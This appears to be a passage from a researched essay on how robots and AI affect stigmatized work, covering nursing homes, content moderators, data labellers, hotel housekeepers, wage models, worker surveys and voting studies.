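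The closest study of this comes from hospital pharmacies, where the work isn't dirty but staff are clearly ranked. In *Reconfiguring Boundary Relations* (2011), Barrett, Oborn, Orlikowski and Yates followed two British pharmacies that each installed a robot to store and pick medicines. They spent 20 days observing and held 41 interviews. Before the robots, technicians walked around the shelves collecting boxes for prescriptions, which staff called "shopping". Assistants, who needed no training, stocked the same shelves and delivered supplies to the wards, largely unsupervised.

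Pharmacists gained time for patients and research. Technicians took courses in maintaining the robot and became the people everyone called when it jammed. One technician said it was "like a step up". Assistants now loaded boxes one at a time at the back of the room, and the software filled their requests only after prescriptions and ward orders. When their bulk orders held up the technicians, a pharmacist capped requests at nine of any one item, and the assistants had to collect larger orders by hand.

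Assistants also had no password for clearing jams. One had to fetch a technician five times in a day to fix a fault that took seconds, and another said she felt like "a second-class citizen". When the robot began dispensing some wrong medicines, pharmacists and technicians assumed that the assistants were loading it badly and stood over them. The cause of the errors was still unknown when the fieldwork ended.

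Most of this came from decisions about people rather than from the machine's mechanics. Pharmacists and technicians planned the installation together for months and left the assistants out. A manager later admitted, "we forgot about them." Barrett and his co-authors suggest that the assistants might have fared much better if they had been given a password and included in the meetings. But the study has no contrasting case, because both pharmacies belonged to the same organization and had the same chief pharmacist. It also didn't measure pay.

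A nursing home could easily repeat the pattern. A nurse might read bed-sensor alerts on a screen and send an aide to deal with each one. The aide would make fewer pointless rounds, but a larger share of her visits would be to people who had fallen or wet the bed.

### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

Japan has the best evidence on what happens to staff, because it adopted care robots early. Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, studied 857 nursing homes that answered a national survey in 2017. About 26% had at least one robot, and the types they chose show which tasks machines took over first:

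| Type of robot | Share of homes using it |
|---|---|
| Monitoring, such as sensors that detect a fall or someone leaving bed | 14.9% |
| Lifting and transfer, including powered suits that aides wear | 7.7% |
| Bathing support | 2.9% |
| Communication | 2.8% |
| Toileting support | 0.5% |

Machines had started to help with monitoring and lifting but hardly at all with washing and toileting, which account for most of the job's physical taint. They could therefore make an aide's job safer while increasing the share of it that people regard as dirty.

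A home that can't find staff may buy robots for that reason, so simply comparing homes with and without robots would mislead. The researchers instead used differences in government subsidies. Each prefecture, or regional government, planned how many robots it would subsidize, usually paying half the price up to about $1,000 each. A home in a prefecture that planned more subsidies was more likely to have a robot, regardless of its own staffing problems. If the plans affected staffing only through robots, the researchers could estimate the robots' effect by comparing staffing in prefectures that planned more subsidies with staffing in those that planned fewer. Prefectures with and without subsidies had similar labor markets beforehand, which supports this assumption but doesn't prove it.

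By this method, robots raised the number of care workers by 28% and of nurses by 39%. All of the increase came from non-regular staff, who have temporary or part-time contracts and fewer benefits. The number of non-regular care workers roughly doubled, from an average of 12 per home. The number of regular employees did not change significantly.

Those effects are suspiciously large. The average home had 42 care workers, so a 28% increase means about 12 more people to pay, while robots had no significant effect on revenue growth. In the simple comparison, homes with robots had only 3% to 8% more staff. Perhaps homes replaced some full-time posts with several part-time ones, or perhaps the method overstates the effect. The survey didn't record hours, so we can't tell whether residents got more care or the same care from more people. But the estimates are evidence against the fear that robots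 quickly replace nursing home staff.

The shift in contracts could suit an aide who wants to work only mornings, but it would hurt one who wants a permanent post, and temporary workers usually find it harder to organize. Managers at about a third of homes called retention a problem, and robots made them less likely to do so. Turnover also fell, but the drop was not statistically significant.

Care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour in 2017, only 7% more than the average minimum wage, and wages were similar in homes with and without robots. A 2021 version of the study reported that robots lowered the monthly wages of regular nurses and suggested that a lighter workload might explain the cut. The theory of compensating differentials predicts lower pay for easier work, but the 2026 version does not include the wage cut among its main findings.

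Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston's follow-up study, *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, used repeated surveys of Japanese homes that recorded which tasks robots performed. Homes that adopted robots had more staff and kept them longer, and care workers shifted effort toward tasks that need a human touch. Residents had fewer pressure ulcers, and staff restrained them less often. Productivity and revenue rose by 2%, according to ITIF's *Robot Adoption in Nursing Homes Is Positively Correlated With Productivity* (2024). However, Lee and colleagues report in a summary of the research that robots that help residents move around were associated with more falls.

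These later results are correlations, and better-run homes may be quicker to buy robots. In the 2017 data, homes with a human resources manager and homes trying to raise wages were more likely to have a robot. "Human touch" is also a broad phrase that could mean more time for conversation, which both aides and the public value, or more time for changing and washing people, which might improve care without improving the aide's standing.

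Managers seem more enthusiastic about monitoring robots than workers do. In a 2020 survey by Eggleston and colleagues, 72% of more than 700 managers agreed that the robots relieve workers' mental stress. In a government survey of workers who had used them, 42% said the robots reduced the psychological burden, and 32% said they visited residents' rooms less often. The questions differed, so the gap is only suggestive.

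### Seven months in one home

Fieldwork can show how a robot fits into a working day, which national surveys can't. *Relatives and Robots*, by Wright and Danely, discusses the seven months that the anthropologist James Wright spent in a Japanese care home before, during and after a trial of three robots. The home gave up all three: Hug, a lifting robot; Paro, a furry robotic seal that responds to touch; and Pepper, a humanoid that led recreation sessions.

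*Are Eldercare Robots Ineffective?*, in Asian Robotics Review, quotes Wright's explanation that "the care robots themselves required care". Staff had to move, clean and start the robots, repeatedly explain them to residents, watch them in use and put them away. Aides soon stopped using Hug because wheeling it from room to room took longer than lifting residents by hand and left less time with them. With Pepper, aides ended up standing beside the robot and copying its movements so that residents would follow. Aides who used to lead the exercises now assisted the robot, which is one reason Wright argues that such machines devalue care work.

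His findings conflict with the surveys less than they first appear to. The most common robots in 2017 were monitoring devices that stay by the bed, while the home Wright studied tried machines that staff had to fetch. If robots create extra work, a home that keeps them may need more people, so higher staffing doesn't show that the work got easier. Wright studied one home during a trial, and homes that kept their robots for years may have learned to use them better. His account still shows how a home could buy a lifting robot and its aides could keep hurting their backs.

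### Companion robots and closer monitoring

Recent robots are more capable, but those in the news often do the pleasant parts of the job. *How large is China's companion robot market?* (Li, Chen and Yu, 2026) describes robots at a nursing home in Shenzhen that recite poetry, play Chinese chess and lead residents in tai chi. The article appeared in August 2026 in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, and its tone is promotional. But caregivers want help with moving people, and older people want robots that prevent falls, according to The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026).

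If robots provide the company and aides do the washing, aides lose the conversations that help them keep their self-respect. That hasn't happened on any scale. *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (ABC News, June 2026) called home robots that are both helpful and lifelike "mostly a pipe dream", though some developers were getting closer.

Monitoring has spread much further than lifting robots, and in private homes it covers the worker as well as the client. The US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 requires electronic records of home care visits paid for by Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. Each record must include the service, client, worker, date, place, and start and end times. The aim was to prevent fraud, and an aide can also use the record to prove that she was there. But suppose she makes eight half-hour visits a day and spends ten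 extra minutes at each one calming or talking to the client. If the agency pays only for scheduled time, she works 80 minutes unpaid and appears in the record as late to the next client.

AI could make this monitoring much more detailed. Software can compare every visit with the care plan, and a sensor that detects a client's fall can also detect how long the aide spends in the bathroom. Better measurement could in principle raise pay. Folbre and colleagues argue that carers have weak bargaining power partly because the value of their work is hard to measure. They also warn that rewarding what is easy to measure draws effort away from the rest. A system that logs minutes and completed tasks would record washing but not comfort. An aide would benefit more from a system that recorded how her client's health changed over a year, although she would also be blamed for declines she couldn't prevent.

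### Will care gain status as other work is automated?

Many people expect the standing of care work to rise once machines do most other work. The economic argument starts from William Baumol's point that productivity grows more slowly in services than in manufacturing. As machines make other goods cheaper, people can spend more on care, and if they still want it from humans, carers become scarce and their pay and standing rise.

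Japan already has a shortage of care workers. Care jobs have about twice as many openings per applicant as the average job, and the government expects a shortfall of 570,000 workers by 2040. Yet pay in 2017 was barely above the minimum wage. The state sets the prices that nursing homes charge, and most homes are nearly full, so they can't raise much more money for wages. The government has paid for robots and created a new visa route for foreign care workers, both of which ease the shortage without a large pay increase.

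American history doesn't support the optimistic prediction either. The share of workers in face-to-face care grew from 3% in 1900 to more than 13% in 2007, according to research that Budig and colleagues cite, while machines took over much of the work on farms and in mines. The care penalty still existed in 2012. It looks larger in their data than in the earlier study, but the people in the sample were older by then, so it may not have grown.

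Public praise doesn't reliably raise pay. During the pandemic, governments declared many carers essential, but Folbre (2020) calculated that essential workers in care services earned about 19% less than other essential workers with similar characteristics. England and colleagues suggest that people may resist paying carers well because they want to believe that care comes from love. Carers could therefore gain respect without earning more.

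Automation elsewhere would also send more people into care. An office worker who loses her job to AI can become an aide after a short training course, but becoming a registered nurse takes years of study. If many people make that move, aides' pay will come under pressure, while licensing will still protect nurses. Nurses would then be more likely than aides to benefit from any new respect for care, and they could use their stronger position to pass more of the washing to aides.

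The argument that aides' status will rise is strongest where the public agrees to pay them more. In New Zealand, a campaign by unions and community groups for equal pay between women and men won elder care workers a publicly funded raise in 2017. Automation might help such campaigns by making a country richer, but voters would still have to agree to spend some of the gains on aides.

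## AI systems in use: content moderators, remote operators and hotel cleaners

AI already does most of the dirty work on social media, whereas robots in nursing homes do little of the washing that makes an aide's job dirty. Content moderators check posts against a platform's rules and remove beheadings, child abuse and other material most people don't want to see. Gebrekidan (2026), in *Unveiling*, compares social media to a "digital public toilet". Users depend on the people who clean it but rarely think about them, an arrangement Hughes would have recognized.

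### What the filters leave to people

TikTok's software scans each video at upload and checks popular videos again, and people review the cases it refers to them, a company executive told a British parliamentary hearing in March 2026 (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Follow-up on Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms inquiry*, 2026). Automation accounted for over 80% of removals in late 2024, according to TikTok (2024), and for more than 97% of 188 million removals in the second quarter of 2026, according to Elton's *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (2026).

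A rough estimate from these figures is that people made at most 29 million of TikTok's 147 million or so video removals in the third quarter of 2024, and at most 5.6 million removals in the second quarter of 2026, a fall of about 80%. Whether each moderator removed fewer videos depends on how many moderators were left. In filings with California's attorney general, TikTok reported "more than 40,000" trust and safety staff for late 2023 (TikTok's *Terms of Service Report*) but only "thousands" for late 2025 (TikTok). If it started with 40,000 people, the average number of removals per person would be unchanged with about 7,700 left. Sky News still wrote of tens of thousands of moderators in November 2025, in a report carried by V2 Radio. If that is right, the average probably fell. But the filings don't separate moderators from other safety staff, and removals don't include the many videos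 that moderators watch and approve.

Even if the average fell, some moderators could be seeing worse material. Gebrekidan's interviewees estimated that about 3% of the 1,000 videos they watched in a day, or 30, could be graphic. Suppose a new filter handles 80% of the graphic videos and 90% of the harmless ones. Out of every 1,000 videos, 6 graphic and 97 harmless ones still reach a person, so the graphic share nearly doubles to almost 6%. Moderators as a group see 80% fewer graphic videos, but a moderator who still watches 1,000 videos a day now sees 58 graphic ones instead of 30. Unless the daily target falls, each moderator sees more graphic videos whenever a filter handles a larger share of the harmless videos than of the graphic ones.

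TikTok maintains that better automation reduces the number of distressing videos its moderators view. That may be true, but the removal figures don't record what each moderator watches. The closest thing to a before-and-after account involves filtering by people rather than software. According to Gebrekidan, moderators in Nairobi and other places in the global South, hired through the contractor Teleperformance, used to watch the most graphic videos first, and London staff reviewed what was left. TikTok then dropped the first round. London moderators said they saw more graphic material for no extra pay and lost the night shifts, which had paid more. This is testimony from a few of the 11 people Gebrekidan interviewed with a union's support, with no count of the videos to confirm it.

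The cases left for moderators are probably also harder to judge. The executive told Sky News that older models could spot a knife, while newer ones can tell a cooking video from a violent encounter. A person once had to make that distinction. In Autor and Thompson's model, workers' pay rises when a machine takes over the simple part of their job and leaves the difficult part. Moderators may not get that raise, because a platform can send the difficult part to workers in a country with lower wages.

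### Pay, targets and psychological harm

The TikTok moderators Gebrekidan interviewed earned £23,000 to £25,000 a year, 13 to 20% below the London Living Wage. TikTok first set them a target of 1,000 videos a day, and later 172 an hour, or one every 21 seconds. They mostly watched at double speed. Anyone who scored below 90% for accuracy three times in a row went onto a "performance improvement plan", which one moderator described as a way of getting rid of people.

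The extra pay that Adam Smith expected for unpleasant work is hard to find here. A moderator named Boris (Gebrekidan changed all the names) pointed out that videos from some countries are far more traumatic than those from others, but that moderators who review the worst earn the same as those who review videos from Switzerland.

The targets also weaken the defenses that stigmatized workers usually build together, such as the banter among London refuse crews. Moderators competed for bonuses, and one could lose a bonus to a colleague who scored 0.2% higher. Time in a wellness session counted against their score, so few felt able to go. One former moderator said he had been embarrassed to show that the videos upset him and had told himself to "man up". Another said that after years of comparing each violent death with a worse one, he had become "a machine with no emotions".

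The strongest evidence of lasting harm comes from lawsuits. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a claim by American moderators over psychological injury. In a Kenyan case against Meta, Facebook's parent company, a psychiatrist diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 former moderators. People who join a lawsuit are likely to be worse affected than their colleagues, so these cases can't show how common the harm is. Neither case includes a comparison of moderators before and after automation.

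Moderators usually sign confidentiality agreements, which make such harm harder to study. In 2021, more than 60 of Facebook's moderators in Ireland publicly asked the company and its contractors to stop using these agreements to keep workers quiet. The agreements partly protect users' privacy, which is a fair reason not to discuss a particular video, but they also discourage moderators from talking about targets and pay, and make it harder for them to describe their work on job applications.

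### Layoffs and strikes in Berlin and London

*Berlin's Striking TikTok Workers Stand Up to a Tech Giant* (Zimmermann and Davies, 2025) reports that about 160 of TikTok's 400 employees in Berlin lost their jobs, most of them in moderation. Staff went on strike for one day in July 2025 (Desmarais, 2025, *TikTok content moderators in Germany strike over AI taking their jobs*) and for four days that September. They wanted three years' salary as severance pay and a notice period 12 months longer. WageIndicator's *Germany* (2025) reports that TikTok planned to close the whole moderation department, give the work to outside contractors and replace part of it with AI. The union, ver.di, accused management of blocking negotiations (Eurofound, 2025, *TikTok, Internal restructuring in Germany*).

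The striking TikTok moderators in Berlin had little leverage because the company had already decided to do without their work. Their slogan, quoted in The Left Berlin's *TikTok refuses to take responsibility* (2025), was "We trained your machines – pay us what we deserve!" The claim has some basis, because moderators' decisions help to correct and train the filters. The coal miners made a similar claim on the machines' output when they won a royalty on every ton, but they won it while the mines still needed them. Losing their jobs also put some of the Berlin moderators' right to live in Germany at risk.

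TikTok staff in London learned on 22 August 2025 that their jobs were at risk, seven days before a ballot on union recognition, according to *TikTok faces first legal action over unlawful union-busting in London* by Foxglove, a campaign group that supports the workers. TechRepublic's *TikTok Faces Legal Action in UK as Dismissed Staff Allege 'Union Busting'* (2026) reports that about 400 had lost their jobs by Christmas. Some of them allege that TikTok dismissed them for union activity. TikTok describes the cuts as part of a reorganization that concentrates the work in fewer places and uses more AI.

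Part of what companies call automation is a move to cheaper workers. Some of TikTok's London moderation jobs were to go to agency staff in other countries (Carroll, 2025, *TikTok accused of 'backtracking' on safety commitments*). Hundreds more moderators have faced dismissal in Ireland and Spain, where part of the work has also moved elsewhere (Israel, 2026, *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*). The consultancy Forrester forecasts that employers will quietly reverse half of all layoffs they have blamed on AI by hiring offshore or at lower wages (Stan, 2026, *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*), which fits what has happened at TikTok. A study of the remaining workers that covered only London would miss most of them.

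In June 2026, Meta said that AI did half of its content review (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*). Its 90% target is for the review workload in certain formats, not for staff as that headline says (The News International, 2026, *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI*). In November, employees told The Guardian that "skeleton teams" were doing the remaining work and that the AI handled nuance badly, especially outside English (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta replied that in its tests the newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations.

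Both sides could be right, because a system that does better on English posts, which are the majority, could do worse on posts in other languages and still have a better average. People whose posts it wrongly removes then appeal, and the appeals go to the smaller teams that remain. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in all of 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026 (*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences*, 2026). Some of that increase may come from more people reporting takedowns to the group.

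### Data labellers and remote operators

AI also creates new exception workers, such as the data labellers who sort and tag the examples from which AI systems learn. Some of them do work as foul as moderation. In January 2023 *Time* reported that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, so that OpenAI could build a filter for ChatGPT. Their employer was Sama, an outsourcing company that also supplied Meta's moderators in Africa.

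Other exception workers help machines that get stuck. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, told US senators in February 2026 that some of the staff who advise its cars work in the Philippines. It had about 70 advisers on duty at a time for around 3,000 cars. Household robots need more help. When the company 1X began taking orders for its NEO robot in October 2025, it planned to have staff watch through the robot's cameras and control it remotely for chores it had not yet learned. Someone who loads a stranger's dishwasher this way does a servant's work, with its social taint, but never meets the household.

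Being unseen lowers these workers' status because people can't respect workers they don't know about, and they tend to give the machine the credit. It also spares remote operators some abuse, such as that from the children who held their noses at London's refuse crews. But domestic cleaners and care aides can win the respect of the families they work for, while an operator who spends ten minutes in each home has no chance to do so.

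Working remotely for a contractor also weakens data labellers' bargaining power. A hotel guest who walks past a picket line can decide to stay somewhere else, but a ChatGPT user sees no sign that labellers in Nairobi have a grievance. The contractor that legally employs the labellers may lose its client if it raises wages, and the client, which sets the terms, can say that it doesn't employ them. Going to court is slow. A Kenyan appeal court did not confirm until September 2024 that former moderators could sue Meta in Kenya.

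Remote operators are likely to have more bargaining power than labellers, because their work is needed immediately. If Waymo's 70 operators stopped work together, cars would soon block streets, and the public would learn that the operators existed. The company's best protection is to have several centers that can cover for one another. Operators in the Philippines and the United States would then have to strike together to have much effect, despite working under different labor laws and probably for very different wages.

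### The housekeeping app

Hotel cleaners can't do their work from another country, and their union has used this well. *UNITE HERE report shows workers can take on tech giants and win* (Harrison, 2026) describes a report that UNITE HERE, the main American hotel workers' union, published in September 2026 with a union federation's research institute. The report draws on interviews with union leaders, workers and academics. Both the report and Harrison's outlet, People's World, side with the union.

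The technology that caused the most trouble was a phone app that assigned rooms. Housekeepers used to work from a paper list in the order they chose, mixing rooms where guests were staying on with checkout rooms, which took more work. The app gave them one room at a time and put VIP rooms first wherever they were, so the cleaners went back and forth with loaded carts. At Marriott, according to Fortune, they passed messy rooms to reach rooms on other floors and worried that managers would discipline them for finishing late. If the detours added two minutes a room, a housekeeper with 14 rooms would lose 28 minutes a day.

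The app took over planning, one of the few parts of the housekeeper's job that called for judgment, but the housekeeper still has to clean the toilets and change the sheets. The refuse truck, by contrast, took over the dirty part of the job and left the driver with the skilled part.

In 2018 contracts covering nearly 100,000 hotel workers were due to expire. The union decided not to negotiate over one device at a time, since new ones kept coming, and asked for a standing procedure instead. The new contracts oblige managers to do several things:

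- They must give up to six months' notice of new technology, tell the union what it does, and negotiate before using it. Marriott workers, who went on strike that autumn, won 165 days' notice.
- They must negotiate over technology that changes jobs as well as technology that replaces them, and the definition covers apps and AI as well as robots.
- They must pay for training, and any new jobs that the technology creates stay within the union's contract.
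- They must offer severance pay to workers who lose their jobs, and those workers have rights to be called back.

Clauses like these covered about a quarter of the union's members by the end of 2019 and cover about two-thirds now. In Las Vegas, housekeepers collected their own data and won back the right to plan their rooms. Employers often overlook or underpay the work that remains after automation. When casinos installed automatic drink dispensers, cocktail servers documented the bartending they were still doing and won the largest arbitration awards in the union's history.

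The clauses are written into contracts, so there is little reason to doubt that the union won them, but their effects are less certain. A union is likely to pick its successes for its own report, and the report as Harrison describes it includes no comparison with hotels that lack the clauses and no figures on pay or injuries. Fortune supports the complaint about the app, though it also quotes the union's spokeswoman. Still, this is about the best real example of workers having a say over the introduction of machines, which might protect them from automation better than bargaining over pay alone.

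The timing of their demands and the place of work help to explain why the hotel workers did much better than TikTok's moderators. UNITE HERE asked for the clauses while the hotels still needed nearly everyone, whereas the Berlin moderators asked for severance after the company had announced the closure. Hotel rooms also have to be cleaned on site, while companies can move labelling and remote operation to cities such as Nairobi, even where that work is just as necessary.

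### If AI replaces office work first

Hands-on workers may gain more from AI's effects on other people's jobs than from its effects on their own. AI has so far advanced faster at reading, writing and coding than at cleaning a bathroom. If it replaces many office workers, hands-on labor could become relatively scarce and better paid, or the displaced office workers could move into hands-on jobs and push pay down.

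Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, built a model of the American labor market that allows for both. In it, a worker's output on a task depends partly on how well their skills match the task. AI can make people more productive at a task, do the task itself, or simplify it so that it takes less skill. Althoff and Reichardt used a survey that has followed a group of Americans since 1979 to estimate how skills affect pay and how people gain skills on the job. They then used language models to rate how AI could change each task under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress.

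In the moderate scenario, average wages rise by 28% and the 90-10 wage ratio falls by 24%. This ratio is the wage of a worker who earns more than 90% of workers, divided by the wage of one who earns more than only 10%. If those wages were $60 and $12 an hour, the ratio would fall from 5 to 3.8. Verbal skills lose the most value, while manual skills keep much of theirs. Clerical jobs decline, and construction and manufacturing become more important.

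Most of the narrowing comes from simplification, which lets less skilled people do jobs they couldn't do before. A hotel cleaner would gain mainly because she could now get an office job, so her employer would have to pay more to keep her. But in the model, the occupations that gain the most workers are often the ones whose relative pay falls the most, because more people can now do them.

These gains depend on who uses AI. Less skilled workers have been slower to adopt it, and when Althoff and Reichardt include the cost of learning to use it, the ratio falls by 15% and average wages rise by only 0.3%. With almost no growth in the average, higher pay at the bottom would have to come largely from the pay of higher earners, who might well resist.

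The model leaves out much that matters for stigmatized work. It assumes perfect competition, so workers earn exactly what they add to their employer's revenue, and there are no unions or employers who can pay less because their staff have nowhere else to go. It gives each occupation a value for everything besides pay, which could include stigma, but AI never changes that value. Workers can also move into any simplified office job that fits their skills, whereas Yang and colleagues' experiment with managers suggests that a former refuse loader might not get an interview.

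How much displaced office workers would lower cleaners' pay depends on how many more cleaners employers would hire if pay fell. Suppose these workers increase the number of people looking for cleaning jobs by 10%. If employers hire 2% more cleaners for every 1% drop in pay, pay has to fall by about 5% to employ them all. If employers hire only 0.5% more, it has to fall by about 20%. Growing demand could cancel this out, because as a country gets richer, people stay in hotels more often and there are more buildings to clean.

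Wage data so far give little sign that pay for hands-on work is rising faster than pay for other work. In May 2024 the median American customer service representative, whose job AI threatens directly, earned $20.59 an hour, about 19% more than the median janitor at $17.27, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If hands-on work is becoming scarcer, that gap should shrink. In 2025 the Atlanta Fed's wage tracker showed pay rising more slowly for the lowest-paid quarter of workers than for the highest-paid quarter, the reverse of the pattern just after the pandemic. Many things besides AI affect these figures, and the lowest-paid quarter is only a rough proxy for manual workers because it also includes workers such as cashiers.

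Stigma might protect pay in the dirtiest jobs for a while, since a former insurance clerk may be as unwilling to collect refuse as many of the men in Oh's experiment were to do another caste's work. But if she takes a warehouse job instead, she competes for the clean jobs that refuse workers would otherwise move to. The wage they could earn elsewhere would then fall, and so would their own pay, especially for those without a strong union.

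## Surveys and voting studies: which work people want automated, and how they react to lost status

For decades, roboticists have defended their work by saying that robots should take over "dull, dirty and dangerous" jobs. A former insurance clerk who would do almost anything rather than collect refuse might agree. Surveys can show whether the people who do these jobs also want them automated, though most recent ones have covered office workers or the general public.

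### Dull, dirty and dangerous

Nakajima and colleagues collected 919 robotics papers from 1980 to 2024 that used the phrase "dull, dirty and dangerous". Only 25 of them (2.7%) defined any of the three words, and only 80 (8.7%) named a specific job. Pilots, soldiers and farmers came up most often, although few people look down on pilots. Flying can be dull or dangerous, and pilots probably came up so often because more than a third of the sources that papers cited for the phrase were about drones.

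The review argues that outsiders misjudge these jobs, partly because they overlook what workers enjoy. Refuse collectors enjoy talking to people on their routes and the company of their crews. Some Indian women who cook on wood stoves walk miles for fuel, which looks like drudgery but also gives them time with other women. Outsiders can also miss harm. By some estimates, official databases leave out up to 70% of workplace injuries, partly because workers are afraid to report them. An engineer who relies on those statistics may overlook some of the jobs that most need a machine.

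Riek and Irani (2025), in *The Future Is Rosie?*, call it a myth that "no one wants those jobs anyway". They trace the idea to Japan's "3K" jobs (*kitanai*, *kitsui* and *kiken*, or dirty, hard and dangerous), which mostly went to migrants and lower-class workers, including the burakumin, descendants of an outcaste group. They accept that robots should clear landmines and toxic waste, but argue that many other jobs are unpleasant only because of how employers run them. Elder care can be safe and satisfying with proper equipment, enough time and decent pay, and dull work gets more interesting when workers control the pace. They conclude that workers are the best judges of whether and how their jobs should change.

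People in stigmatized jobs usually see themselves in a positive light, which Ashforth and Kreiner's research suggests is partly a defense against contempt. This is better evidence that they want to keep their jobs than that they want to keep every task, since an aide can be proud of her job and still want a machine to do the lifting. Some workers do want the whole job gone, such as the Indian sanitation workers who campaign against sending anyone into a sewer. Reactions can also be mixed within one workplace. When a researcher took a robot to a hospital, the first thing a nurse said was "Oh, you're here to take my job away," but other staff then wanted selfies with it.

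### What workers want to hand over

In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about tasks from their own jobs. Workers rated how much they would want an AI system to do a task for them if it could do it completely, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"). Before answering, they considered how much they enjoyed the task and whether automating it might threaten their job.

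Shao and colleagues count an average answer above 3 as a positive attitude, and 46.1% of the 844 tasks met that threshold. But 3 on this scale means "moderately", so a task that averaged 2.9 doesn't count as positive even though people moderately wanted a machine to do it. Only 6% of tasks averaged 2 or less, and only 7% averaged 4 or more. Each person rated about four tasks, so roughly seven people rated a typical task, and many tasks near the middle could easily have averaged on the other side of 3.

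In 69% of answers of 3 or higher, people said they wanted to free up time for high-value work. They cited the repetitiveness of the task in 47% and stress in 26%. People were somewhat less willing to give up tasks they enjoyed or whose automation might put them out of a job. If manual workers think the same way, their answer will depend on what is left for them to do. A refuse driver may be glad to stop lifting bins because the driving remains, but a helper whose job shrinks to collecting sofas has no better work to spend the time on.

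The survey can't test this because it excluded physical robots and kept only tasks that people do on computers. It could include an aide's record-keeping but not her bedside work. It also recruited respondents through Prolific, Upwork and LinkedIn, so they are probably more comfortable with technology than the average worker.

*Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (Armstrong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) surveyed more than 9,000 workers in nine countries about robots as well as AI. More workers expected benefits than harm to their safety and comfort, their pay and their autonomy. Those who felt valued by their employers or whose jobs involved solving complex problems were more optimistic. Many people in stigmatized jobs have neither advantage, so they may be less optimistic about automation than the average suggests.

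### What would make people leave their jobs

*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) reports another survey, conducted in June and July 2026, which asked 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India how much guaranteed income would persuade them to give up their jobs. Jacobs works at Oxford and at Google DeepMind, which supported the survey. Most people would leave for a guaranteed income equal to their current salary, but 20% would stay even if offered 120% of it. That share was 17% among blue-collar workers and 21% among white-collar workers, so attachment to a job is nearly as common in manual work. But "blue-collar" is a broad category, and the figure may not hold for refuse collectors or cleaners.

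In Jacobs's model, the lowest income that would persuade a worker to leave her job equals her salary plus the value to her of whatever else the job gives her, such as purpose, company or standing, beyond what she would have without it. For a stigmatized job, the value of standing can be negative. Suppose a refuse worker earns $36,000 a year, values her crew's company at $4,000 and would pay $6,000 to escape the public's contempt. She would leave for $34,000. If a mechanical arm then replaces her crew and the contempt remains, she would leave for $30,000, because the job is worth $4,000 less to her at the same salary.

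The survey fits this reasoning loosely. People who valued work mainly for status would leave for a median of 60% of salary, against 70% for those who worked mainly for pay and 80% for those who valued the work itself. After Jacobs adjusted for income, occupation and other differences, the first and last groups each differed from the pay group by about two points. Over half of the status group said they would start a business or look for another job. A former refuse loader might find that harder than most, given how managers treated applicants with dirty jobs on their records.

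### Jobs the public would keep for people

In a 2017 survey by Pew Research Center, 85% of Americans favored limiting machines mainly to jobs that are dangerous or unhealthy for people. The question did not cover dirty or low-status work, and a limit based on harm to workers is easy to support.

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. People rated each job twice, first with AI as it was and then with an imagined AI that did the job better than people and cost less. Support for automation rose from 30% of occupations to 58%. Friis and Riley conclude that most resistance is about performance and will fade as AI improves. The method may exaggerate the rise a little, because people who answer the same question twice, with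 only the AI changed, can guess that their answer should change too.

People opposed automating about 12% of occupations however good the AI was, because they found it morally repugnant. Friis and Riley measured this repugnance on a scale from 1 to 7. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a blog post about the study, lists the highest and lowest scores. Clergy scored 5.91, childcare workers 5.86 and marriage and family therapists 5.64, while file clerks scored 2.17. Each person rated ten occupations, so each score rests on about 25 people, and small differences between jobs mean little.

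The survey covers manual work, but it asks about whole occupations, so it doesn't measure how people feel about automating particular tasks. Someone who finds it repugnant to replace a childcare worker might still welcome a machine that changes diapers. The occupations that people morally object to automating pay more on average and employ more White and more female workers, but childcare is among the worst paid for the skill it requires, as England and colleagues found. People accepted automating cashiers and conveyor operators to a greater extent than the technology allowed. If public objections slow automation at all, they will mostly do so for workers who are already better off.

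### How people vote after automation

In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) studied votes for European parties that combine nationalism with hostility to immigration. To measure each person's exposure to robots, they estimated which jobs someone with the same characteristics would probably have had before robots spread. A person's current job is a poor measure because someone who lost a factory job to a robot may now work in a shop. They weighted each job by how easily machines could do it, then multiplied the result by how quickly the country was installing robots.

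For example, suppose a factory job scores 0.8 for how easily a machine could do it and a shop job scores 0.3. Someone with a 60% chance of the factory job and a 40% chance of the shop job has a vulnerability of 0.6. Someone with a 10% chance of the factory job and a 90% chance of the shop job has a vulnerability of 0.35. If the country starts installing robots twice as fast, the gap in exposure between the two people doubles.

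People more exposed to automation were more likely to support the radical right. A summary by Bocconi University gives gaps of over 3 and up to 6.5 percentage points between more and less exposed people, which is large when average support was about 5%. The result held after allowing for people's attitudes to immigration and globalization and their sense that their status was threatened, so lost status can't be the whole explanation. In an earlier version of the study, which covered 14 countries from 1993 to 2016, Anelli and his co-authors found that exposed people also felt worse off, were less satisfied with democracy and felt less able to influence politics.

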